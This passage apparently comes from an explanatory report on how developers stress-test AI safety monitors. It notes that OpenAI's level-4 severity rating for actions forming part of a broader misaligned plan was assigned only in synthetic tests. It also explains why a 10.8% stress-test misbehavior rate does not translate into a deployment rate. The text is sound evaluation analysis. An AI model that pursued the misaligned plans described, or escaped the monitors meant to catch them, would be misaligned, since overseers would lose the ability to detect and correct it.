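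Stress tests are also the only way to check whether a monitor can detect behavior that hasn't occurred yet. OpenAI reserves level 4 of its severity scale for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. As of the GPT-5.6 card, its monitor had assigned level 4 only in synthetic tests of whether it worked. Without those tests, a count of zero in real traffic could mean either that no model had followed such a plan or that the monitor couldn't recognize one.

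A stress test measures only the chance that a model misbehaves in the situation the test creates. To turn the 10.8% into a rate for deployment, a developer would need to know how often users create a similar situation and whether the model behaves the same way when the situation is real. The developer can measure the frequency from traffic if the situation is common enough to count. If it has never occurred, the developer has to estimate how likely it is to arise and can't get that number from any published rate.
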